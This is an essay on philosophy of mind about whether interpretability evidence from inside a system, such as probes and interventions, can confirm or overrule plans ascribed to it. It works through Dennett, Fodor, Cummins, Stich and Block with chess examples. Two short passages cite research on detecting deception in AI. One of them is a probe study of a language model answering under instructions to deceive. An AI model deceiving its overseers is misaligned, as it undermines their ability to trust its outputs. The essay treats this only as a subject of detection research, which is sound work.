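# Whether looking inside a system can confirm or overrule the plans we ascribe to it

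## The intentional stance and evidence from inside a system

People explain one another's behavior by ascribing beliefs, desires and plans, and they readily do the same for animals and machines. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) explains a chess computer's refusal to take your knight by saying that it knows the capture opens a line of play in which it would lose its rook, and that it does not want that to happen. Anyone who has played against a chess program has probably used this kind of reasoning to guess its next move. A plan ascription is a claim that a system has a certain plan, made because it predicts or explains what the system does.

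We could test whether the ascription is true by giving the program positions where the knight really is free, or where the rook falls after six moves instead of three, and seeing whether its choices still fit the explanation. We could also open the program and look for a calculation in which the rook falls. The programmer of an old-fashioned chess machine could do that by reading the code. This is harder with neural networks, because training sets their millions of inner numbers instead of a programmer writing them by hand, but researchers now have methods for finding out some of what goes on inside. Such findings are called mechanism evidence because they concern a system's inner workings, while ordinary tests concern its inputs and outputs.

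Evidence from a system's behavior can conflict with evidence from inside it. A chess program might decline to take a knight in every position where taking it loses a rook, even though nothing inside the program amounts to foreseeing the loss. Or an internal calculation might represent the loss but have no effect on the move. Whether the internal evidence settles such cases depends on what people are claiming when they ascribe a plan.

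### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock is broken. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to further those desires.

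The predictor ascribes the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. The beliefs are all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. The desires are the basic ones, which in people include survival, food and comfort, plus desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to them. False beliefs need a separate explanation. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool usually believes, rightly, that he seems to see one. The predictor also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the system's performance requires.

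The chess computer's purpose is to win, and it has access to the rules and the position. So it ought to want to keep its rook, as a means to winning, and it ought to believe that taking the knight loses the rook, provided that this is true and the loss is not too many moves away. The predictor therefore expects it to leave the knight alone. If it takes the knight, the predictor lowers the estimate of how far ahead it sees. No step involves looking inside the machine.

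Dennett raised the worry that one could ascribe beliefs to anything on these terms. His example was a lectern, which one might describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description yields no new prediction, because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay there, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. With the chess computer, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to get a prediction at all.

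Two of Dennett's claims about the stance matter here. The first is that anyone is free to adopt it or not, but the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle, without ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He asked whether people would then have beliefs only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a regularity that exists whether or not anyone describes it. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and still fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

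His second claim is that the existence of a belief can be confirmed "only by an assessment of the success of that strategy". For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense, although he added that rich and versatile behaviour severely constrains what such a system can be like inside. He was opposing the view that having a belief is like having a virus. On that view, the belief that there is milk in the fridge is either in your head or not, and an outside observer can at best make an educated guess. A sufficiently advanced physiology could look at the brain and "trump" every test that relies on behaviour, history or culture.

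Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) did accept that looking inside a system can improve predictions. He wrote that physical-stance predictions beat design-stance predictions, which in turn beat intentional-stance ones, but that the better predictions usually take an unbearable amount of labour. An engineer who has traced the chess program's workings may well foresee a blunder that an ordinary opponent would not. The engineer is then the better forecaster, but on Dennett's view it does not follow that the engineer has found where the machine's real beliefs are.

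### What a plan is, on four views

On the instrumentalist reading of the intentional stance, ascribing a plan to a system is a tool for prediction, judged only by how well it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hard form of this view, whose holders deny that beliefs exist in any sense but still talk about them because the talk is useful. Dennett sometimes came close to this position. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* quotes a 1987 passage in which he sketched an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs and desires, though the idiom is "practically indispensable". If the idea that a chess computer is protecting its rook stops being useful, we replace it with a better one. On this view, the machine never had a plan that the idea could be wrong about.

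On the real-patterns reading, which Dennett worked out in 1991, beliefs and plans are patterns in behaviour, and a pattern is real if describing it compresses the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a soft instrumentalism, on which beliefs are about as real as equators. An equator is not a physical object, but it can be true that a country lies on it. Unlike on the harder view, a plan ascription can be false, because there may be no such pattern. Behaviour here includes dispositions, meaning what a system would do in a given circumstance, whether or not that circumstance ever arises. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) illustrate how much dispositions can settle with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. Perhaps it means to mislead its owner,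 or perhaps it has merely learned that whining opens doors. They suggest observing what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical, and recommend altering a language model's prompt for the same purpose.

Representationalism is more demanding, since it holds that having a belief or plan requires an inner state that carries its content and helps cause behaviour. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept at least the bulk of that picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The state must not only store the content but also be ready for use in drawing inferences or deliberating about means to an end. Representationalists differ over the format of these states. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that they are sentences in an inner language of thought, while others think they are more like maps. Either way, however well the ascription predicts its moves, the chess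 computer plans to save its rook only if something inside it represents the line that loses the rook and is part of the reason it moves elsewhere. Smith and colleagues lean towards an intermediate position, on which finding an explicit representation inside a language model would perhaps be sufficient for ascribing a belief to it, but is not necessary.

The fourth view, psychologism, began as a thesis about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block gave the name to the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the inner information processing that produces it. Two systems could then behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other, such as a machine that looks up every reply, not intelligent at all. Psychologism rules out some ways of producing behaviour but does not require any particular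 one, human or otherwise. If Martians who trade with people and enjoy their films turned out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, they would still be intelligent, in Block's judgement. Applied to plans, psychologism implies that whether the computer planned to keep its rook depends on the process that led it to refuse the knight. Unlike representationalism, it does not require that process to contain a state with the plan's content.

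These views differ in how much they require of a system's internal workings, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief and desire on that basis, from those that look to dispositions and interpretation up to representationalism. These requirements also determine how evidence about mechanisms bears on an ascription. A representationalist who finds no inner state of the right sort has to withdraw the ascription. On the real-patterns reading, the same finding matters only through what it implies about behaviour, including behaviour nobody has yet observed.

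### Counting the bits

The real-patterns reading needs a measure of compression, which Dennett introduced with six printed frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row a program put ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making five black bars, a pattern he called bar code. The program then altered some of the dots with random noise. Sending any such frame dot by dot to someone who cannot see it takes 900 bits, one for each dot. But if the frame has little noise, a much shorter message can give the rule, "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white" and so on, and list the dots that break it. By this criterion, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

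Exceptions are what make the criterion strict. Picking out one dot among 900 costs about 9.8 bits, so a plain list of some ninety spoiled dots is already as long as the picture. Cleverer codes do better. If a fraction *e* of the dots is wrong, the cheapest way of recording which ones costs about 900 × *H*(*e*) bits, where

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

Correcting the errors takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong. If a quarter are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames, it takes about 730, which is still a small saving. If half are wrong, as in the noisiest frame, it takes 900, so describing the bars and then correcting them takes, if anything, slightly more bits than sending the raw dots. Dennett concluded that we should not speak of a hidden bar code in that frame, even though the same program made all the frames.

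Dennett also considered the reverse case, in which the bars are visible but nothing printed them. He began with black dots scattered densely around five columns and sparsely between them. He then repeatedly placed a small window, three dots high, at random spots in the frame, each time changing all the dots inside to the majority colour. After many rounds, the smudges had sharpened into bars. An expert could tell these frames from the first set by the exact position of the edges. Dennett argued that even someone with strong evidence about which process was at work may reasonably ignore the difference and go on saying "bar code". Fodor, as Dennett presented him, would want to look behind the frame for a process in which the pattern exists in pure form.

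The sums carry over to chess. Say that a position allows thirty legal moves. If each is equally likely, reporting the one that the computer played takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Dennett reckoned that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them. Ascribing to the computer the wish to win and a decent grasp of the position thus narrows thirty moves to six, and reporting one move among six takes about 2.6 bits. (In 1991 Dennett rated the stance more highly and thought that it could usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves; that would leave three, at 1.6 bits.)

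Then come the exceptions. If the computer goes outside the six on a fraction *e* of its moves, each move costs on average

*H*(*e*) + (1 − *e*) log₂ 6 + *e* log₂ 24 bits,

where the first term records whether this move is an exception and the others say which move it was. At one exception in ten the cost rises from 2.6 to about 3.3 bits. At one in four it is 3.9, and at four in five it is back to 4.9, since a player choosing at random would stray from six given moves out of thirty exactly that often. Over forty moves with one exception in ten, the ascription saves about 66 bits, less whatever it takes to state the ascription once.

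Two refinements matter for plans in particular. A plan is more specific than a wish to win, so "it is protecting the rook" adds something only if it narrows the six sensible moves further, say to two, for as long as the plan is supposed to last. The description must also belong to a general scheme. One could "send" a frame by calling it F, but Dennett pointed out that a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. Inventing a new plan to fit each move would likewise only seem to shorten the description.

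More than one pattern can meet the criterion. One observer may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while another uses a complicated one that makes fewer errors but takes more work for each prediction. Both could make money betting on what comes next. Dennett thought that two interpretations of one person could each predict well over the long run and yet disagree on a crucial decision, with no deeper fact to show which of them described the person's real beliefs.

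### Reading a network and changing it

A neural network's inner activity consists of large arrays of numbers, which successive layers compute from the input. To find out what information the activity carries, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks. To test whether a chess network's activity carries the move after its next one, for instance, researchers would record the activity at some layer for many positions, label each record with the move the network later made, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, only computes a weighted sum of the numbers. Stronger probes score better but are harder to interpret, because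 a strong enough probe may be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the activity. As a check, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels shows little.

Even an accurate probe only shows that the information is there to be read. An intervention goes further: the researcher changes the inner activity and sees whether the behaviour changes. One method erases what the probe found, by removing from the activity *h* its component along the probe's direction *w*:

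*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activity from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output moves towards that of the first input, the copied part was carrying something the network uses. Researchers can also steer a network by adding a chosen direction to its activity. All of these tests can mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour may survive the erasure of information because the network holds a second copy, and that an erasure may damage more than its target. Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but it does not show how the behaviour normally comes about.

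A network may carry information that it does not use because the information is left over from earlier processing or goes along with something else the network needs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case of this in a network that counts black shapes in an image. They ran the network on a picture of two objects and on the same picture with one object removed, then copied the activity at the remaining object from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from the correct 1 to 2, although probes there could recover the count only poorly. In the last layers, probes read the count from the same places with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activity did not change the answer. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a part of the network is idle, just as a successful probe does not prove that the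 network uses the information.

Language models show a milder version of this. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the model's activity into many separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and to which the answer was also sensitive flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent, so the features that mattered only to the probe had some effect. The probe's overall direction did influence the model's answers, but most of the features it weighted most heavily were not the ones to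 which those answers were most sensitive.

Plans pose a further difficulty because they concern the future. Lookahead is inner computation that represents later states or actions and uses them to choose the present one, and a probe can test only for the representation, not its use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about what comes later in a text may reflect anticipation, or may just help with the current prediction. Similarly, if a chess network registers an undefended rook in order to choose its present move, a probe could use that information to guess a capture two moves later, even if the network doesn't represent the capture. A stronger case for planning needs an intervention that changes both the later target and the steps that prepare for it. If researchers replace the state that seems to represent the later capture with one that represents a different capture,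 the network should play the moves that lead to the new capture and then make it.

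## The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early"

Researchers can swap a stored target for a different one only if the system stores a target. Dennett's best-known chess example concerns a program that apparently did not. In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett describes a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." He reprinted the review in *Brainstorms* (1978).

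Chess teachers warn beginners against bringing the queen out in the first few moves. The queen is worth much more than a pawn or a knight, so it has to retreat when one attacks it, and the opponent gets another piece into play each time. The designer added that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. An opponent who heard the remark would therefore know what the program would do and how to profit from it.

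Dennett observed that the program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing on any of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". He called the trait an emergent property of the program's computations, "in an entirely innocent way". He was arguing against Fodor's view that beliefs are inner sentences. People could win games by ascribing this belief to the program, even though it contained no such sentence.

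### An ascription without an inner counterpart

The designer was describing how the program plays, and the evidence for the description is the games. If the queen comes out early in most of them, it would be odd to withdraw the remark because the code contains no sentence about queens, since the designer never implied that it did. In *True Believers*, Dennett made the general point by separating two empirical claims. The first is that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in what they do, which he considered established beyond doubt. The second is that a roughly similar pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behavior. He thought there were reasons to believe this too, but not overwhelming ones, and that someone could doubt it and still accept the first claim.

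Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* that behaviour can be orderly without an inner copy of the order, because selection, whether by evolution or by learning, can lead a system to follow a good rule that is not stated anywhere inside it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. Getting the queen out early is a bad rule, so selection for good design does not explain it, but a program can just as easily develop a bad habit that nobody wrote down.

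Before drawing a conclusion from the missing sentence, we need to check that it is missing from what the machine represents while it runs, and not just from the program's text, as the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) pointed out in *Inexplicit Information*. Suppose the text contains only a general rule that in circumstance C the machine should make it a goal to deploy its highest-rated piece. The rule does not mention the queen, but if C regularly arises in the opening, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running machine will regularly make it a goal to deploy the queen. Researchers could make the same mistake with a neural network if they searched its trained weights, which correspond roughly to the program's text, and ignored the activity that an input produces.

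Cummins thought this case was boring, and probably not the one Dennett meant. He then described machines that never build such a goal. One considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds nothing acceptable. Its programmer designed the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, so the scoring rewards aggression. Pawns and knights can seldom do anything aggressive in the opening, so their moves score badly and the machine soon reaches the queen. Another machine uses poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. A third simply executes the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game.

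The designer's remark fits all of these machines because they all bring the queen out early in an ordinary game against a good opponent. Cummins's descriptions imply that they would differ in unusual games, though he did not dwell on this. If the queens come off the board in the first few moves, the machine with the general rule will start pushing its rooks forward. The machine that works upwards from its least valuable pieces will leave the queen at home whenever a bishop has a sufficiently aggressive move. Against a weak opponent who never threatens the knights, the machine with the poor tactics may not move its queen at all. Only the machine with the explicit instruction will bring the queen out regardless. Looking inside would therefore show in which games the designer's remark will mislead, but would not refute it.

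Cummins himself drew a stricter conclusion. He accepted that describing a system by contents it nowhere represents is common and useful, and he called such content inexplicit information. But he denied that even the machine with the explicit instruction *thinks* it should get its queen out. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "follows" the rule of stretching when pulled. He thought a belief must at least be a representation that exists in the system, can serve as a premise in reasoning and can be revised in response to evidence. The machine's record of where the pieces stand can meet these conditions, but its queen rule does not. Cummins remarked that, in the case of the machine with poor tactics, the goal of an early queen really belongs to the opponent.

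In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) tried to save the ascription by treating it as a desire. He proposed that a system tacitly wants whatever its behaviour has the function of bringing about, even if no inner state represents that outcome. In this sense, we say that a fungus that strangles roundworms wants to eat them. The proposal works for the machine with the explicit instruction, because its programmer wanted the queen out. It works badly for the others, because their early queens are side effects that no one intended. A designer who calls the trait a flaw in a rival's program doesn't mean that the program has the function of exposing its queen.

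### Fodor's line, and where plans fall

Fodor accepted the example in *Psychosemantics* (1987) but denied that it threatened his view. He distinguished the contents that a machine computes with from the rules by which it computes. A chess machine works out its moves by operating on representations of the board as it is and as it might become, so those representations have to be explicit. The rules for getting from one representation to the next may be written down inside the machine or simply built into the way it runs. "Get the queen out early" therefore has to be explicit only if the machine uses it as a step in choosing a move. Dennett's program apparently does not, so the thought never occurs to it, and representationalism does not require it to have an inner sentence with that content.

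Chandler reports the slogan for this view, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", and Fodor's comparison explaining why we make such ascriptions anyway. People called many liquids water before chemists found that the properties that mattered belonged to H₂O. They still call muddy or salty samples water, but these are derivative cases. Similarly, Fodor could let us keep saying that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, while holding that only ascriptions that pick out a real inner state can explain what a system does.

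The word "plan" covers things on both sides of Fodor's line. The program's plan to get its queen out early may be a standing policy that shows up in game after game. Such a policy can be built into the way the machine runs, so finding no representation of it is little evidence against the ascription. But a plan can also be a particular line of play. Beginners often try to put the queen on h5 and a bishop on c4, so that both attack the f7 pawn beside the enemy king, and then capture that pawn with checkmate. If a machine is following this plan in Fodor's sense, the possible positions it computes with must include the one in which the queen has taken on f7. A thorough search that found no representation of that position would count against the ascription.

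A machine could still play the whole attack without foreseeing anything. It might have one instruction to bring out the bishop, another to put the queen on h5 when the bishop is on c4, and a third to capture on f7 when only the king defends it. Cummins drew a similar contrast between two ways of repairing appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged and infers that he should check the plug, while an expert just checks it. Cummins expected the expert to be quicker and to make different kinds of errors.

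The chess machines should differ in the same way. Suppose the opponent has a pawn on g6, which could capture a queen on h5. A machine that represents the mate on f7 and works backwards from it can put its queen on f3 instead, which also attacks f7. A machine with only the three instructions either loses its queen or gives up the attack. So on this narrower sense of "plan", evidence from inside the machine and evidence from its behaviour should usually agree, provided someone tries enough positions. Fodor and Dennett disagree about a machine with so many instructions of this kind that it always seems to find another way.

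### Two reasons for going to the office

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that everyday talk of beliefs implies more about what is inside people than Dennett allowed. Folk psychology is the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires don't exist.

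In an example from Ramsey, Stich and Garon, Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes that she can do so from her office. She also wants to speak to her research assistant and believes that he is at the office. Either would be reason enough to go. Yet we think it makes sense to say that she went because of the e-mail, and that the other reason played no part that day. For this to make sense, her beliefs must be separate states, each with its own content, and one must be able to cause an action while another does not. They called this feature propositional modularity.

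Some neural networks seem to have no separate inner item for each thing they have learned. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* contrasts them with older computer models of the mind, which manipulate inner symbols according to rules. In a network, units raise or lower one another's activity until the activity settles. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge sixteen simple sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. They then trained a second network of the same shape on those sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The second network learned the extra fact, but they could not point to any connection or group of connections that held it. Every sentence is stored across all the weights, and each weight helps to store many sentences. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network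 gave an answer because it had stored that dogs have fur and not because it had stored that cats do.

They concluded that if human memory works like this, then we have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once supposed burning things gave off. On this argument, belief ascriptions are claims about discrete inner states, so if there are no such states, the ascriptions are false however well they predict behavior.

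Dennett disputes that beliefs are separate sentences in the head. He thinks they look that way largely because we state them in words. Conversation often demands more precise statements than the states behind them warrant, as when a customer in his example asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. We are then tempted to suppose that the head stores precise statements. *Real Patterns* treats talk of beliefs as an indirect measurement of dispositions spread throughout the brain and body. Such a measurement can be accurate even if no separate part of the person corresponds to each belief.

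This deals with the neatness of beliefs better than it deals with Alice. Suppose a queen move both defends a pawn and threatens a bishop, and the chess program would play it for either purpose alone. If we remove either the threat or the need for defence, the program makes the same move, so tests of this kind can't show which purpose led to the move when both were present. But a record of the machine's workings could show that the program found the defence first, settled on the move and never evaluated the threat. Many people would then say that it moved its queen to defend the pawn. Dennett could reply that the record is a fact about the order of processing, and that there was never a further fact about the plan. But we could still use the record to answer a question people ask about one another, as when a jury wants to know why someone did something.

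The case from networks is also weaker for plans than for stored beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon rejected the idea that a passing pattern of activity could be a belief, because beliefs last for years and people have many at once, while a network has only one overall pattern at a time. But a plan to mate on f7 may last only a few moves. So even if a network's weights store all its information inseparably, its activity at a given moment may contain a separate state for the planned capture. Researchers have to check this for each network, and one with only four hidden units was unlikely to show what a large one can do.

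Dennett thought a poor match between beliefs and brain states would be no disaster. In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), he recommended trying Fodor's bold theory first and seeing where it leads. Biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units realised in stretches of DNA, even though the molecular details may turn out to fit this classical idea so badly that, strictly speaking, there are no such genes. Dennett thought psychologists could likewise retreat to an instrumentalist view of beliefs when they knew more. On that view, if the search for inner beliefs failed, we would change our account of what beliefs are but keep using them to predict.

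### Stich's complaint and Dennett's answer

Stich had been challenging Dennett for a decade by then. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) traced what Dennett gained by making ascriptions independent of inner workings. He retold Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's inner processes model Mary's as closely as you like. Sally produces the same actions with a quite different computational strategy, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the ordinary actions of all three equally well, so the intentional stance treats them alike. On this view, no discovery about neurons or programs could show that people lack beliefs. Dennett wanted this result because he thought that human dignity and moral responsibility depend on our having beliefs, and he did not want brain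 science to be able to undermine them.

Stich's main complaint was that the resulting notion of belief fits people badly. The predictor ascribes the beliefs a system ought to have, but we often ascribe to people beliefs they ought not to have. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat. An astronaut who puts his craft into a spin may have made an arithmetic slip, or he may have known about a nearby asteroid and forgotten to allow for it. We understand both explanations, and we blame him differently depending on which is true. In Stich's view, a theory that ascribes beliefs only to ideally rational systems cannot express either explanation.

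The queen remark is open to the same objection. A chess program ought to believe that the queen should stay back in the opening, so someone who followed Dennett's instructions strictly would ascribe that belief and predict the wrong move. The designer predicted better by ascribing a foolish belief, presumably after watching the program play. Dennett's rules allow false beliefs that have a special explanation, but the only explanation here lies in the program's design. So the most famous ascription in his writings depends on some knowledge of how the program departs from good chess, even if that knowledge comes entirely from its games.

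Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that he used "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, and did not require a believer to accept every consequence of its beliefs or never to contradict itself. In *True Believers* he added that when a person's thinking goes badly wrong, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. On this view, it is an objective matter where the ascriptions fail. His view is more plausible for someone who is deceiving themselves than for the boy with the wrong change, whose mistake we can usually describe exactly.

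Stich also doubted that Dennett's halfway position was stable. He argued that if the best theory of the brain contains nothing that corresponds to beliefs, we should say that there are no beliefs. In his view, the success of talk about beliefs proves little, since discredited theories often predict fairly well and atheists still use the legal phrase "act of God". Dennett responded in *Real Patterns* by asking why talk of beliefs works. A nautical chart helps a sailor off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas does, because the chart gets the coast right. Astrology also describes elaborate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them. This answers the comparison with "act of God", since that phrase predicts nothing. It is a weaker reply to the example of an old scientific theory that predicted well within limits. There Dennett has to rely on his doubt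 that neuroscientists will find anything as good and as easy to use as talk of beliefs.

### What rich behaviour demands of the inside

After defending a definition that mentions only successful prediction, Dennett conceded a "severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer" near the end of the main argument of *True Believers*. He explained the constraint with a thermostat.

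A thermostat has no idea of a room or a boiler, though we might grant it half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Connected differently, the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. All we can really ascribe to it is the belief that something is too much this way or that, and that a certain action will correct it. Now suppose we give it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also let it choose its own fuel, find the cheapest reliable supplier and check the weather stripping. Each addition requires more machinery inside, and the device can reach its internal states by more routes and use them in more inferences. It also becomes harder to move to another job, and nobody could use this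 one to run a train without rebuilding it. Dennett thought that at some point on this scale, though at no exact one, we rightly say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

Dennett also gave an engineering reason for expecting order inside. Giving a system ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more freedom in what it does, tends to multiply its internal complexity many times. A brain is finite but copes with almost unlimited variety, so it must have some efficient and extendable way of representing things. He expected some loose version of Fodor's language of thought to prove correct, although he warned that the main argument for it was that nobody had thought of an alternative.

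The definition has not changed, but how much we can infer about a system's inside now depends on the range of behaviour that an ascription covers. We can also infer behaviour from the inside. If a device's wiring can hold no more than one thermometer reading, we know without trying that it will not lower the heating when someone tells it that the guests have left. An inspector who reports this has predicted untested behaviour, with less work than testing everything, and has not overruled the behavioural evidence by finding that a belief is missing.

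The queen remark can easily be true even though the program contains no sentence to that effect, because it describes only one habit, and almost any machinery can produce one habit, as Cummins's examples show. A richer ascription would be easier to refute by looking inside the machine. Suppose the designer had said that the program brings its queen out to tie down the enemy king, gives up the idea when the king is safe, and returns to it when a new weakness appears. For that to be true, something in the machine would have to keep track of the king's safety and affect what the queen does. If an engineer showed that nothing did, the pattern the designer saw probably came from a lucky run of games.

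### Complete knowledge of the mechanism

Even a complete view of the mechanism may not settle such questions. Dennett described a case where we have one, the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. What happens to a cell at each tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are, the cell stays as it is. If three are, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. This rule is the whole physics of that world and nothing in it is hidden, so anyone with enough patience can predict every cell perfectly.

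Certain arrangements of cells nevertheless behave like objects. A group of five on-cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and another arrangement, called an eater, can swallow a glider in four ticks. Mathematicians have proved that such parts can form a general-purpose computer. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells, and that a screen showing it with millimetre-wide cells would be three kilometres across. Since the computer can run any program, it can play chess against itself.

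A viewer who knows only the Game of Life's rule sees a vast flicker of dots. A viewer who guesses that the pattern is a computer can predict it from the symbols it manipulates, though a stray glider may break the machine. A viewer who has worked out which streams of gliders stand for which moves can predict the next stream in a moment by asking what White's best move is. This last viewer is using the intentional stance, which avoids computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, even though the mechanism is in full view.

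The example shows that facts about a mechanism are not automatically evidence for or against a plan we ascribe to it. A list of which cells are on could not confirm or refute "it is trying to trap the bishop." To use the cells as evidence, an investigator has to find the arrangement that represents the board and see what the program does with it. Researchers who study the insides of chess networks face the same task, except that nobody knows in advance which patterns of activity represent what. If they find nothing, there may be no plan, or they may not have worked out how the network represents it.

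### When two ascriptions predict equally well

Finding the code does not guarantee a single answer either. *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella. Dennett gives the remark about getting the queen out early as an example of the personal quirks that such interpretations pick up. The observers' accounts mostly agree, and each observer dismisses his own mistakes as noise. Each sometimes wins a bet about her behavior that the other loses. If their wins follow no pattern that would let either of them improve his account, the tie lasts.

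The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose view of belief was close to Dennett's, had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objected that Brown and Jones differ in what they predict as well as in the words they use. In an extreme version of the example, Brown expects Ella to take her own life and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Jones may count this as one of the errors he had always allowed for, which would be no more arbitrary than Brown's excuse when he wrongly expected her to order the steak.

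Dennett considered whether evidence from inside Ella would decide between Jones's and Brown's interpretations. He granted that in the last seconds, or fractions of a second, the evidence would shift sharply in Brown's favour, and that someone who had examined enough detail earlier might have predicted even this. But that person would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both interpreters had agreed to ignore such detail for the sake of practical prediction. So neither the shift nor the wrong prediction that follows it refutes Jones.

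This is persuasive only if the inner evidence comes late or is very hard to get. Suppose Brown and Jones disagree about the chess program. Brown thinks it wants its queen out early, and Jones thinks it wants to attack with whatever it can. Over a hundred games, they make the same prediction about the queen in eighty, and each is right in ten of the other twenty. An engineer then discovers that the program considers its least valuable pieces first and reaches the queen only when they have no attacking move. If the ten games Jones got right are those in which a bishop had an attacking move, the engineer has found a pattern in what Brown took for noise. Adding this short exception to Brown's account gets all twenty games right. By Dennett's own standard, this breaks the tie, because the amended account predicts more and is only slightly more complex. Brown might have found the exception without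 the engineer by sorting the games he got wrong.

The engineer might instead find that the queen's moves depend on hundreds of small weightings, so that the only way to predict the ten games is to run the whole program. This evidence would be accurate but would help neither Brown nor Jones, and on the real-patterns reading they would remain tied. A representationalist would disagree, and would say that if one of those weightings turned out to carry the content "attack", then Jones had been right all along, whatever the score.

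## Blockhead: a machine that looks up every reply

The chess programs that bring their queens out early all work out their moves, however badly. Block imagined a machine that only looks up replies people have written in advance. He used this machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, to argue for psychologism. If his argument succeeds, looking inside a system could reveal something that overrules any amount of successful prediction.

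Block started from the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought people made poor judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question, and Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. So Block gave his opponents a better definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say, including things no judge would think of. He even let them assume they could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

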